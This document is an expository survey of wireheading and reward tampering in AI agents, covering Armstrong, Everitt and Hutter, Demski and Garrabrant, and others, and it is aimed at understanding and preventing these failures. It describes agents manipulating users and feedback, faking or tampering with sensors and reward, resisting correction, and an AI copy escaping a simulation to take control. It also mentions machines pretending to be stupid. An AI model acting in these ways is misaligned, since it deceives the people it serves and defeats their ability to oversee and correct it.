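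An agent may force the answer even when doing so guarantees a loss. Suppose the threat upsets the user, which lowers the plan's value by 0.4 whichever drink they want. If the agent takes the forced answer at face value, it still values the plan at 2.6, which is more than asking. Yet the plan is 0.4 worse than simply bringing coffee, whether the user wants tea or coffee. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes the general possibility that an agent will accept a guaranteed loss on every reward function it considers possible in order to push its learning in a chosen direction.

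To fix this, the forum post proposes that the agent predict changes to its goal with a model that leaves out the agent's own influence on them. The model doesn't have to be accurate, and the post admits that this looks like "weird doublethink". The agent would still want to learn, and in the digit example it would want to play unscored rounds for practice.

The post offers less hope for agents that can look only a few steps ahead. It compares them to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan that falls due just after that. In two years he will care about the following three years and start worrying about the debt, which would spoil his present plan, so he now has a reason to stop his later self from worrying. A short-sighted value learner could similarly sabotage its later selves, because they will look at a different stretch of the future.

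### Keeping the expected belief fixed

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) used the term *motivated value selection* for an agent's manipulation of the process that determines its values. The agent could do this without threatening anyone, for example by choosing whom to ask, asking when people are tired, or phrasing its questions in a leading way.

His main example uses the same numbers as the drinks example, but the agent is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. In the naive version, it scores everything by a fixed mixture and refuses to ask, as in the first row of the table. In the sophisticated version, it scores by its later beliefs and has worked out that the answer would be "cake", but its probability for each goal stays at 0.5 unless it asks. Asking would commit it to one cake,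 worth 1, while causing three deaths without asking is worth 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, so it still doesn't ask.

An agent that already knows what the answer will be should already believe it. Armstrong turned this into a condition called *conservation of expected ethics*. For every candidate function u and every action a,

E[P(u is right) after a] = P(u is right) now

Asking the user about drinks satisfies the condition. The probability of coffee is equally likely to move to 1 or 0, so its expected value remains 0.5. Forcing the answer to be coffee violates the condition if the agent takes the answer at face value, because the probability is then certain to move from 0.5 to 1.

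Armstrong found that this was not quite enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is easier to make before it acts. Making the easy one has an expected value of 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. If a reliable source then says that the right thing is the hard one, the agent will make one of that, worth 1. It would rather not hear this, although the news leaves the overall probability of each goal at 0.5. But the news does change the probability of each goal *given* which thing is easier to make. Armstrong therefore required the condition to hold given any fact. He had no example of an agent that meets this stronger condition and thought it might be too strict to be useful.

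Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, built a related condition into an agent that learns from rewards. A person has a utility function u* that the agent doesn't know. The agent acts and brings about a state s, and the person responds with an *inner reward*, ř = u*(s). The agent receives only the *observed reward*:

r = d(ř)

Here d is the *self-delusion function*. It works like the program in Ring and Orseau's delusion box, but it alters only the reward, and it depends on the state.

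Treating the reward as evidence about the utility function does not by itself remove the agent's incentive to wirehead. When the agent observes reward r in state s, it discards every candidate utility function that gives s any other value, so its estimate of the state's utility always equals the observed reward. Everitt and Hutter proved that an unconstrained learner of this kind values actions exactly as a reward maximiser does.

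In their chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose. Both candidate utility functions assign 0 to the neutral position. One, with probability 2/3, assigns −1 to losing, and the other, with probability 1/3, assigns +1. The unconstrained agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to 1. A reading of 1 after a loss rules out the first function, so the agent scores the plan at 1.

Everitt and Hutter prevent this by comparing two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report r in state s, and C(r | s) is the probability that the right utility function gives s the value r. The agent may take an action only if

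B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state the action might lead to. With the sensor stuck at 1 in a lost game, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, but C gives it only 1/3, so the constraint forbids the plan. Losing with a working sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

Any action that passes this test leaves the agent's expected belief about the right function where it was. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not tell you whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Their theorem states that the value of a permitted action reduces to

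V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

where the sum runs over states and candidate functions. The observed reward has disappeared from the formula, so the agent can't gain by changing it. The designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor or find out from the agent's internal states whether it has done so. It is enough to be able to read off the two probabilities.

### What the theorem assumes

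The proof concerns an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that at least one action is permitted and that B and C agree whenever the sensor is working. To show that the agent will learn the *right* function, Everitt and Hutter also assume that the sensor goes wrong only if the agent deliberately interferes with it.

This last assumption is important because an expected belief can stay fixed while the agent learns something false. Suppose the two chess functions were equally probable and the agent rewired its sensor to swap −1 and +1. In a lost game, each reward would still have a probability of 0.5, so the action would pass the test. But the agent would then conclude that the wrong function was right. Under the theorem, the agent has no incentive either to make the swap or to avoid it.

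The candidate functions can cause trouble too. One candidate might value a state by how high the observed reward is. This function would fit everything the agent ever observed, accurate or not, and would favour tampering. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions may start with too little probability to matter, or that designers could restrict the candidates to functions that ignore the state of the sensor.

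The most serious limit is that the agent takes only one action, so it never gets to use what it learns. Everitt and Hutter left the extension to many steps as an open question. They reject maximising the theorem's formula directly with the agent's current probabilities at each step, because the agent would then have a reason to stop its later selves from learning, and perhaps to remove its ability to learn altogether. Their own agent uses its later beliefs and relies on the constraint to keep it from biasing them.

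They did test the one-step agent in a small simulation with 20 states, made up of five situations, each with four possible sensor conditions. The reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum of 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with a working sensor. Two well-chosen states known to be free of tampering were enough to work out the probabilities of all ten candidate utility functions.

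### Letting people change the goal

To prevent the agent from manipulating its learning process, the designer has to specify that process carefully in advance. If it involves "asking a parent", for instance, the designer has to define both asking and parents. People will also want to repair the process when it goes wrong, but *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* warns that a process humans can modify at run time will almost certainly be open to manipulation.

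A different approach is to allow the change and remove any gain from it. Armstrong proposed an agent that is indifferent to changes in its utility function. When a signal tells it to switch from u to v, its new utility becomes

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

Suppose the factory agent expects 1,000 points if it keeps making paperclips and 5,000 if it switches to a function that counts pins. Its utility after the switch is the number of pins minus 5,000 plus 1,000, so it expects 1,000 either way. If it secretly arranged to make 8,000 pins, the formula would subtract 8,000 instead of 5,000. The signal to switch passes through a random process with a tiny chance of blocking it permanently, so that "no switch" could actually happen.

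Before the signal arrives, the agent acts as if it would pursue paperclips forever. Armstrong acknowledged that the agent would therefore give up any amount of what it will later value for a tiny gain now. For example, it would scrap all the pin machines for one more paperclip. It might also let the equipment that receives the signal decay, or build other agents without that equipment.

### Tampering with the function, the feedback and the inputs

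In their paper on reward tampering, which also examined Hibbard's proposal, Everitt and colleagues asked which incentives to tamper each of these designs removes. An agent can tamper with the program that computes its reward, or with the feedback that people use to train or correct that program. Everitt and colleagues count both as tampering with the reward function. The agent can also leave the program alone and falsify its inputs, like a self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

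They draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through that thing to its reward. Such a chain doesn't prove that the incentive exists. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) classes this kind of analysis as descriptive, because it takes the graph as given and works out what the agent has an incentive to do. If the graph leaves out an arrow, the conclusion may be wrong.

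Their main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks and is corrected if the agent passes the user. The agent can also walk onto two tiles that switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises observed reward | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
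| Scores by its current function and foresees that a new function would change its later choices | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Scores by its current function and ignores that effect | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence about the right function | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
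| Uses the function that a harmless fixed policy would have led to | Predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds, and collects them |

Neither the second nor the third agent has any interest in switching the tiles, but the second resists correction. The second is the realistic agent from the earlier section on self-modification, where its foresight made it safe. The third makes the same forecasting error as the ignorant agent, which here lets the user correct it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

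The last two agents address tampering with feedback, because neither gains by making the user say something false. The agent that treats corrections as evidence, which the paper calls a *direct learning* agent, has an incentive only to make them more informative. This is usually welcome, but it could lead the agent to forcibly interrogate the user. The last agent relies on what the user would have said if it had followed a policy designed to have little influence on the user. However, it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

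The remedy for false inputs is the same as in the previous section, to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world or on its whole history. A history-based reward can't solve all three problems alone, because the old function can't penalise the agent after a new one has replaced it. But the remedies can be combined. An agent could learn from evidence and also ignore the effect of changes to its learning process, so that it would not resist if the user replaced that process.

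### When people are the evidence

A direct learning agent needs a rule for how likely each answer is under each possible goal. The designer has to supply this rule, because the agent never observes the right goal and so can't learn from experience how answers relate to it. If the designer's rule for the drinks assumes that users tell the truth even under threat, the agent will treat a forced "coffee" as proof that the user wants coffee, as in the second row of the first table.

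A common rule assumes that people are roughly rational, choosing better options more often than worse ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that this does not describe answers the agent has tampered with. It may not describe honest behaviour either. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still learning how to get what they want and so choose badly at first. They prove guarantees for several ways of inferring such a person's goal, and prove that in some settings no guarantee is possible.

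Influencing the evidence is not always harmful. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies systems that learn from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Its interfaces are meant to bring those choices closer to the preference model that the learning program assumes, without changing what people ultimately value. If this works, the choices become better evidence of those values. Threatening people makes their choices worse evidence, because the choices no longer depend on what they want.

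The problem is harder when the agent changes the user's wish itself. Suppose it gets a tea drinker to prefer coffee. The user then honestly reports wanting coffee, and the agent correctly believes it. Bringing coffee is worth 3 by the new wish and 0 by the old one, and no rule about evidence can determine which should count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the policies a system may use through *meta-preferences*, such as preferences about how far it may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. Limiting the system's policies is the right approach, but if the system has to learn the meta-preferences from the same people, it may be able to influence those as well.

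### Influence without touching anything

In *Stable Pointers to Value*, Abram Demski (2017) separated an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. The easy problem arises when designers can put the whole utility calculation in a box, but the agent might tamper with it. Having the agent evaluate possible futures with its current utility function solves this problem. The hard problem arises when nobody can build the box, because the aim is to satisfy a person. The agent then needs a reason to satisfy the person that isn't also a reason to make them easier to satisfy. Demski doubted that Dewey's uncertainty over utility functions was enough, because it is not obvious how to set that uncertainty up.

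He also argued that the easy problem can turn into the hard one when the utility function is fixed but too difficult to calculate. The agent is then *logically uncertain* about it, as someone might be about a distant digit of pi. In his example, an AI's utility function is defined by what an imaginary human society would decide after deliberating under ideal conditions. The AI can't simulate this society, but it can reason about it. It works out that the society would run a simulation of the real world, with an exact copy of the AI inside, and that the copy could escape and take over the deliberation. The copy decides whatever the AI decides, so the AI has a reason to choose to take control and make the society's values as easy to satisfy as possible.

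The drinks are a smaller example of this. Suppose the right drink is defined as the one the user would choose after ideal reflection, and that this reflection includes consulting a perfect copy of the agent and following its advice. If the agent decides to recommend coffee, the copy does too, so coffee becomes the right choice, worth 3. The agent has brought this about without threatening the user, altering a sensor or rewriting any code.

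Demski suggested that the AI ignore any influence its decision has on its estimate of the utility function, and count only its influence on the real world. This resembles causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its action would cause. If the agent held the probability of each drink at 0.5 while comparing recommendations, it would score coffee at 1.5 and gain nothing from knowing about the copy. But to follow this rule, the agent must distinguish its reasoning about the real world from its reasoning about the definition of its goal, although the same agent appears in both.

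## Does the utility function stand outside the agent?

Demski's AI could make its own goal easier without tampering with its hardware. By contrast, an older objection is that some piece of hardware has to calculate an agent's utility, so perhaps raising that hardware's output is all any real agent can want. If so, the agent that ranks paperclips exists only in theory, and a physical version of it would choose Overwrite or Rewrite. Whether the objection works depends on what "utility function" refers to, and people use the phrase for four different things.

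### Four meanings of "utility function"

| Meaning | Is it outside the agent? | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical function | Yes, since it has no location | No |
| A description of the agent's preferences | The description is, but the preferences are not | Only by changing what it would choose |
| A computation stored in hardware | No | Yes, like any other physical object |
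| The maker's intention | Yes | Not what the maker intended then, but perhaps what the maker wants later |

The function that maps each history to its number of clips is an abstract object, like addition. 2 + 3 would still equal 5 if every calculator on Earth were destroyed. Similarly, an agent can make its hardware compute a different function, but the old function still assigns 10 to a history with ten clips. This is why Rewrite scored 10 by the current function even though the replacement would return 9,999.

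The second meaning comes from decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, such as transitivity and continuity, then there is a function U such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected U. The theorem doesn't require anything inside the agent to compute U. It also leaves the scale open, because if U fits the preferences, so does aU + b for any positive a. If U gives 1,000 to Build and 10 to Overwrite, then 5U + 200 gives them 5,200 and 250 and describes the same preferences. Switching from U to 5U + 200 makes nobody better off, so a utility function in this sense contains no score for the agent to raise.

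Economists and philosophers disagree about whether such a description refers to anything in the agent's mind. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha 2015) contrasts a mentalistic interpretation, which treats utilities as psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, which treats them as mere representations of preferences. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List 2016) gives the example of Franz, who leaves his office for a cappuccino at Starbucks. We explain this by saying that he prefers to drink coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and the office does not. A behaviourist takes this explanation to redescribe a pattern in his behaviour, while a mentalist takes it to refer to mental states that are as real as electrons.

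Dietrich and List defend mentalism. They compare economics with archaeology, whose evidence is old pots but whose theories are about how people lived. Similarly, choices can be evidence of a preference without being all there is to it. They also distinguish the mind from the brain, and reject the view that economists should explain choices by brain processes instead of mental states. On their account, we could not learn what an agent prefers just by finding a cell that stores a number.

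Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing agents, but that we need the behaviouristic one to say how agents ought to choose. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even people who want everyday psychological explanations should read the preferences in these models behaviourally. We can predict whether a machine will wirehead without settling this dispute, because the prediction is about choices, and the machine's program is good evidence about choices it has not yet faced.

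A description can also fit a machine that has no stored utility function. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that finds things that look blue and shoots them with a laser. Observers may say that its goal is to minimise blue, but the robot only follows its program and has no internal score that it could raise.

Tampering is possible only under the third meaning, because a stored function is a pattern in memory, and actions can change memory. Heinisch listed three ways the pattern might change: by accident, because programmers try to correct a mistake, or because the agent tries to wirehead.

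The maker's intention would exist even if nobody had built the agent. It affects the agent's choices only through what the maker builds or says. An agent can know that its maker wanted paperclips and still rank outcomes by the number in the register.

### The argument that every physical agent will wirehead

Curt Welch put the objection forcefully in 2011, in an online discussion of Dewey's paper on learning what to value. A commenter on Heinisch's post made much the same case. It has six steps:

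1. A machine that selects its own behaviour must contain hardware that computes a measure of how good its options are.
2. The machine does whatever gets the highest measure.
3. Its goal is therefore to make the measure as high as possible.
4. The hardware is part of the physical world, so the machine's actions can alter it.
5. Altering it can make the measure higher than any amount of honest work could.
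6. A machine that is able to alter the hardware, and has learned what this would do, will therefore alter it.

Welch argued against Dewey's claim that an agent with its own utility function escapes the problems of a reward maximiser. According to Welch, such an agent, once built, amounts to two machines, one that calculates expected value and another that picks actions to maximise the result. It makes no difference whether we call the first machine part of the agent or part of its environment, because the second can try to modify it either way.

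The commenter on Heinisch's post also said that people seldom wirehead because the skull makes the hardware hard to reach and because people who have never felt the current don't know what they are missing. AI builders would have to rely on the same two protections, by limiting what a machine can do to itself or what it understands. If a machine got past them, the builders would switch it off and try another design.

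Welch did allow for workarounds. In some designs, the value might be so entangled with the rest of the machinery that a machine tampering with it would destroy itself before it could benefit from a higher reading. He expected an arms race between such workarounds and growing intelligence, which might limit how intelligent machines could become.

Tyler, who had started the discussion, agreed only in part. He thought agents like Dewey's would probably wirehead unless their designers took special care, but he didn't think all such systems must. He also thought the evaluator's location made some difference. Designers can build the goal directly into an agent that contains its evaluator, but an agent whose evaluator is part of the environment has to work out the goal from a reward signal. He conceded that this might not matter much for wireheading.

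The first step is true of most machines that plan, though not of the blue-minimising robot. The fourth step is plainly true. The problem is that the phrase "the highest measure" changes meaning between the second step and the third.

When the factory agent compares its plans, its evaluator scores Build at 1,000 and Screen, Overwrite and Rewrite at 10 each. The agent chooses the plan with the highest score. In step 2, "the highest measure" means the highest of these four scores, which all exist before the agent acts, but in step 3 it means a number that the evaluator will produce afterwards. Rewrite would make that later number 9,999, but the agent doesn't use it to compare plans. It would do so only if the designer had built an evaluator that predicts its own future output, as in an agent that judges by the later reading.

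Welch might reply that the agent could tamper with the comparison itself so that Rewrite ranks first. But something has to select the tampering. If an earlier comparison does, it also scores plans by clips, and a plan to rig the next comparison leaves ten clips in the tray.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes two designs that separate the meanings. In the first, the agent's goal is to get high output from a built-in reward box, so it will look for a way to take control of the box, even if the box punishes attempts to modify it. In the second, the designers run the predicted outcome of each plan through the box, which gives a low score to the plan to hack it. Both designs fit Welch's picture of one machine that calculates value and another that picks actions. In both, the box's output determines what the agent does, but only the first agent has a reason to tamper with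 the box.

The same point holds for a simpler program, which tries integers one after another until it finds one that satisfies a fixed equation, then prints it and halts. Suppose that printing a certain integer would set off a disturbance that rewrites the equation in memory so that the integer satisfies it. The program tests that integer against the original equation, rejects it, and goes on to the next. This program is very limited, since it takes no input and acts only once. But the physical-measure argument is supposed to cover every machine that selects by a measure, so one exception is enough to refute it.

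### The stamp collector

In one parable, a robot always chooses whatever will leave it with the most stamps. Some philosophers study it and find that it is a program with a few sensors and a model of the world in its memory. They conclude that it can't really be collecting stamps, because the stamps are outside its head, and that it must be trying to raise its internal stamp counter.

De Blanc's reply applies here too, since the program can base its choice on a prediction about the stamps or on one about the counter. The program in the parable also has no special access to its counter. The counter is a physical pattern in a chip, just as the stamps are physical objects in a drawer, and no separate operator inside the robot controls it.

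Their explanation also doesn't explain how the robot chooses. They were puzzled about how it could choose outcomes with more stamps, and answered that it chooses outcomes with a higher counter. A real explanation would describe how the program builds a model from its sensor data, predicts the number of stamps after each possible action, and outputs the action with the highest predicted number.

A robot could instead run a program that predicts the counter, so someone in the story tests it by offering a choice between one stamp and ten extra points on the counter. The robot takes the stamp. It still takes the stamp when the offer rises to an unimaginably large number of points, and then to the largest value the counter can hold. The philosophers respond that refusing the points must give the robot some other internal quantity, which they call "stampyness". When that explanation fails too,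 they propose a smaller quantity that arrives at the instant of choice, before anyone can interfere.

Their first theory could be tested, and its prediction was wrong. The later ones would fit anything the robot did, so they are trivial in the same way as the utility function built from an agent's own policy.

The robot's choices in the parable are invented, so they aren't evidence of how real machines behave, but they show that the two hypotheses differ and how an experimenter could tell them apart. The parable also treats the counter hypothesis as more complicated, because the program would have to predict the stamps and then their effect on memory. That is fair for a robot that already has a good model of stamps, but for a programmer starting from nothing, the counter may be easier to specify, as the register was in the factory.

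### Two calculators

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Morality as Fixed Computation* compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first works out what 2 + 3 is, while the second works out what it will itself output in response to those keys. The first is right only if it shows 5, but the second could show 5, 6 or 4,000 and still be right, because showing a number makes that number the correct answer.

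Circuits determine what both calculators display, so we can't infer that a calculation is about a calculator's circuits just because those circuits produce the answer. The physical-measure argument relies on this inference to get from step 2 to step 3. An agent that judges plans by how many clips they would leave is like the adding calculator. An agent that judges plans by what its evaluator will show is like the self-referring one, because it can make a plan succeed by changing the evaluator.

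The comparison also raises the problem of how to identify an error. Suppose a knock makes the adding calculator show 6. We would call this an error, but we can't tell that from the circuits alone, since a working calculator for some odd function might contain exactly the same circuits. We have to compare the display with what the calculator used to do or with what its maker meant it to do. Similarly, examining an agent's hardware can show what its stored function computes now, but not whether that is what it ought to compute.

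Yudkowsky was writing about an AI whose programmer tells it to do what the programmer wants. In his example, the AI gets 20 units of utility from 20 units of something the programmer weakly desires, 60 from 30 units of something the programmer strongly desires, and none from things the programmer doesn't want. If the programmer weakly wants something scarce, the AI gets the most utility by making the programmer strongly want something plentiful, such as iron atoms.

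This AI has no reason to change its own evaluator, yet it treats its programmer like a self-referring calculator and counts the programmer's wishes as right whatever they turn out to be. Yudkowsky considered several repairs and rejected them all. If designers put an upper limit on utility, the AI will still prefer a programmer who wants something it can supply with near certainty. If they forbid it to change the programmer, it can't hold a conversation, since talking to people changes them. His underlying objection was that people don't judge a future good merely because they will want something then and get it; few of us would ask someone to make us crave something easy to supply.

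Demski and Garrabrant suggest that such failures may involve a confusion between using a utility function and mentioning it, like confusing snow with the word "snow". An agent uses its function when it scores a future with it, and mentions it when it treats the function's output as part of that future. They add that identifying this confusion doesn't obviously show how to fix it. An agent that has to learn a person's values can only refer to them indirectly.

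### The Lebowski theorem

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach condensed the physical-measure argument into a joke. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* reports his tweet that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". Bach named this the Lebowski theorem after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Stanisław Lem had a similar idea in his novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which a clever machine first considers whether doing a task is easier than getting out of it. Some of Lem's computers pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them in peace.

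Despite its name, the theorem has no proof. It compares the difficulty of two activities but doesn't show that both achieve the agent's goal. Writing to the register may be much quicker than making clips, but it doesn't make any. Effort matters to the agent only if its utility function includes it, or if it uses up time and resources that the agent needs for its goal. A reader of *The Lebowski Theorem*, a post that sets out both sides of the dispute, asked whether the argument assumed a lazy AI and noted that many people pursue goals far harder than getting drugs.

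The post quotes Omohundro's example of a chess machine that keeps a count of its wins in memory. If the machine models chess and winning correctly, it will predict that raising the count wins no games. It will also predict that a version of itself that spent its time raising the count would win fewer games, so it will work to prevent itself from becoming that version.

According to the post, a defender of the theorem has two answers. One is that Omohundro's machine is too much like a person. Its programmers gave it a routine that decides who has won and a counter for the results, so it has no reason to care about "really" winning. The defender is right that if the machine's function ranks the counter, the machine will raise the counter even if it understands what its programmers meant. But the defender needs to show that the function *must* rank the counter, and the presence of a counter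 in the machine does not show that.

The other answer is that people who worry about AI are inconsistent. They say it is extremely hard to give a machine the right goal, yet they expect a chess machine to understand winning well enough to reject anything that only looks like it. On this view, if programmers can define winning that well, they should be able to define safety too. The post suggests in reply that designers will have many chances to get a safeguard wrong, and that a single failure could be catastrophic.

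Leaving the evaluator alone is a much weaker property than having the goal the maker intended, because a machine with the wrong goal can also refuse to edit its counter. Suppose its programmers defined winning badly, so that its utility function ranks outcomes by the number of chessboards in winning positions. Editing the counter adds no boards, so the machine won't do it, but it may fill the world with tiny chessboards, as another reader of the post imagined.

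An agent can also avoid work without tampering. One reader imagined a paperclip maximiser that stops work because it concludes that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips. If its utility function ranks outcomes by the total number of paperclips anywhere, no plan can increase that total. This machine is as idle as Bach's, but it has not altered its reward, sensors or memory.

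### Agents inside the world they act on

The physical-measure argument is right that an agent's evaluator is a physical thing, a fact many formal models leave out. Demski and Garrabrant call AIXI *dualistic* because it exists outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels. They compare AIXI to Alexei, a video game player who sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and nothing in the game can change him.

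Emmy, by contrast, lives in the world she is trying to change. She is an *embedded agent* and differs from Alexei in four ways: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Any real factory controller would also be an embedded agent.

The factory agent refuses Rewrite because its evaluator is intact when it compares the plans and because it predicts what Rewrite would do. Both conditions can fail when an agent is embedded in its world. An agent smaller than its world can't model everything, so it may accidentally damage its evaluator. For example, it might run its processor faster to make more clips, and the extra heat might corrupt the memory that stores its utility function.

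Such damage can be hard to undo. If the function stores the value of each clip as +1 and a fault flips the sign, the agent will prefer fewer clips to more. It will then resist repair, just as it would resist the correction of a badly written function.

An agent that foresees this has a reason to guard its evaluator for the sake of the clips. Demski and Garrabrant point out that, to an embedded agent, its future self is just another part of the environment. The agent would protect the function its future self will use just as it would protect the wire-cutting machine. Omohundro expected advanced systems to need something like internal police forces or immune systems, which would themselves have to stay free of corruption.

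Embeddedness also makes it unclear how an agent should compare its plans at all. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note and cares only about money. If it knows its own program, it may be able to work out that it will take the five. The probability that it takes the ten is then zero. To find the value of taking the ten, it needs the probability of each result given that action:

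P(result | ten) = P(result and ten) / P(ten) = 0/0

which is undefined. An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it looks for a proof that taking the five yields more than taking the ten, and takes the five if it finds one. If it will in fact take the five, then "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true in formal logic, because a false condition implies anything. Using Löb's theorem, Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that searches for long enough will find such a proof. It then takes the five, which makes what it proved true.

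This is not wireheading, since the agent has a sound utility function and nothing has altered its evaluator. But the reply to the physical-measure argument relies on the agent comparing what each plan would lead to, and there is no agreed general account of how embedded agents should do that. The reply shows that physical agents need not wirehead, though it doesn't guarantee that a particular agent will choose well.

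### When a part of the agent captures the evaluator

So far, the agent has been a single thing with one utility function. Armstrong's post *Superintelligence and wireheading* divides it into five modules and asks what happens if some of them become much more capable:

- I interprets evidence and estimates the state of the world.
- S suggests possible plans.
- P predicts the outcome of each plan.
- V assigns a value to each predicted outcome.
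- D makes the final decision.

A module can fail because its rules of thumb stop working when it has more computing power. Armstrong imagines that P uses a rough definition of a human being and gains the power to search through trillions more possibilities. It then starts to classify things everywhere as human, and predicts that rocks and waterfalls will answer questions. An agent with a useless P acts randomly and is mostly harmless, but if V's ratings become random while the other modules still work, the agent may competently pursue something terrible.

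Armstrong is more worried that a module will become very good at its task as written. D's task is to pick the action that V rates highest. If D learns to predict V's ratings, it might choose actions that make V give artificially high ratings later, or rewire V to do so. It would then protect V to keep the ratings high. The agent as a whole would be wireheading, even though V ranks states of the world and has never favoured tampering.

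Suppose that V rates Build at 1,000 and "rewire V to rate everything at 9,999" at 10, and that the agent faces ten decisions in a row. If D picks the option with the higher rating at each decision, it picks Build every time. If D instead maximizes the total of the ratings it acts on, it rewires V first, because that yields 10 + 9 × 9,999, or 90,001, while ten rounds of Build yield 10,000.

A commenter asked why anyone would end up with the second kind of D. Designers would train D to make the present decision well, and training it to improve the ratings of future decisions would be strange. The commenter also doubted that S, P or I would seek more resources, since any plan to acquire them would have to go through V. These are strong objections. They suggest that the danger comes from the same confusion as before, between picking the option with the highest rating and aiming at high ratings.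 Armstrong's case needs a D that has confused the two, and being able to predict V does not by itself cause that confusion.

The fault in the example would also be easy to detect. D has to choose a plan that V rates at 10 when one rated at 1,000 is available, so a simple program that compared D's choices with V's ratings would detect the mismatch. A D that only broke ties would be harder to catch, as would one that coordinated with S so that V never received the better plan.

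Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar conflict between a subsystem that forms beliefs and a subsystem that uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, the second may try to fool the first. They admit that treating the two as separate agents with their own goals isn't very realistic. Still, they recommend designs that stay safe when one part outgrows another, and they see a general difficulty in delegating work to parts. For example, someone who wants a house needs a subsystem that builds stairs. That subsystem must be simpler than the whole, so it can't contain the entire goal, but it has to actually build stairs rather than just convince the rest of the system that it is doing so.

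Designers who write every module themselves can at least decide what each one compares. They lose this control when they find a program by searching through many possible programs, as machine learning does. The search keeps programs that score well on the cases it tries, and in those cases a part that picks the best current plan may behave identically to one that aims at high ratings.

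## What makes satisfaction counterfeit: definitions of wireheading

In Armstrong's agent with five modules, one module rewires a second to give high ratings. The first module achieves its goal, but the second would have rated the plan poorly before it was rewired, and the designer may have wanted a third thing. Whether this counts as wireheading depends on whose goal the ratings represent. Definitions differ on this, and some don't specify it.

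The loosest usage covers almost any reward that someone gets without doing what the reward was for. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), includes forging banknotes, hacking a school's computers to change grades, paying for good reviews and using contraception. Tim Tyler proposed "utility counterfeiting" as the general term, covering the "wirehead problem", in which an agent gets utility directly, and the "pornography problem", in which it manipulates its senses. Overwrite would be an example of the first and Screen of the second.

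One reader objected that calling a satisfaction "counterfeit" assumes that it is worth less. Pain from a damaged nerve is as bad as other pain even though it warns of nothing, so pleasure that signals nothing might be as good as other pleasure. A definition of wireheading therefore needs a criterion for what makes a satisfaction counterfeit.

### A gap between true and substitute utility

Heinisch's 2012 definition starts from the fact that agents have limited computing power. An agent can't calculate the exact utility of everything, so it uses a substitute that is easier to calculate and usually gives similar answers. Heinisch called an agent *wireheaded* if it systematically exploits a difference between its true utility, calculated on reality, and its substitute utility, calculated on its model of reality. An agent *wireheads itself* if it deliberately creates or looks for such differences.

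By this definition, the factory agent that chooses Screen because it believes pictures produce clips is wireheaded, since the plan has a substitute utility of 5,000 and a true utility of 10. But the agent isn't wireheading itself, because it doesn't know that the two utilities differ.

The definition depends heavily on the word "true". One reader asked whether he could have an electrode implanted and avoid the charge of wireheading by signing a statement that his true utility function favoured it. Another pointed out that we can consult the intentions of an AI's designers, but that nobody designed animals. Heinisch seems to have used two standards. For machines, Heinisch compared the utility function as written with the machine's "true purpose". For people, Heinisch thought that an "icky feeling" of acting against one's own goals could reveal a gap, even if the person couldn't state either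 function.

Yudkowsky replied that the human and machine cases are different. A person who wireheads satisfies one part of themselves, usually the part that values pleasure, and neglects other parts that care about the outside world. The AI in these examples has no such conflict. It does exactly what its definition specifies, and it counts as wireheaded only by the standard of its programmers' ideals.

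### Control of the measuring system

In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), Armstrong accepted that the goal may be someone else's and tried to say what is special about how the agent fails to reach it. His example is an AI rewarded for raising air pressure. It clearly wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who set the reward, or makes every barometer show high pressure. It also wireheads if it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a disaster, but Armstrong doesn't consider it a central case of wireheading because it really does raise the pressure.

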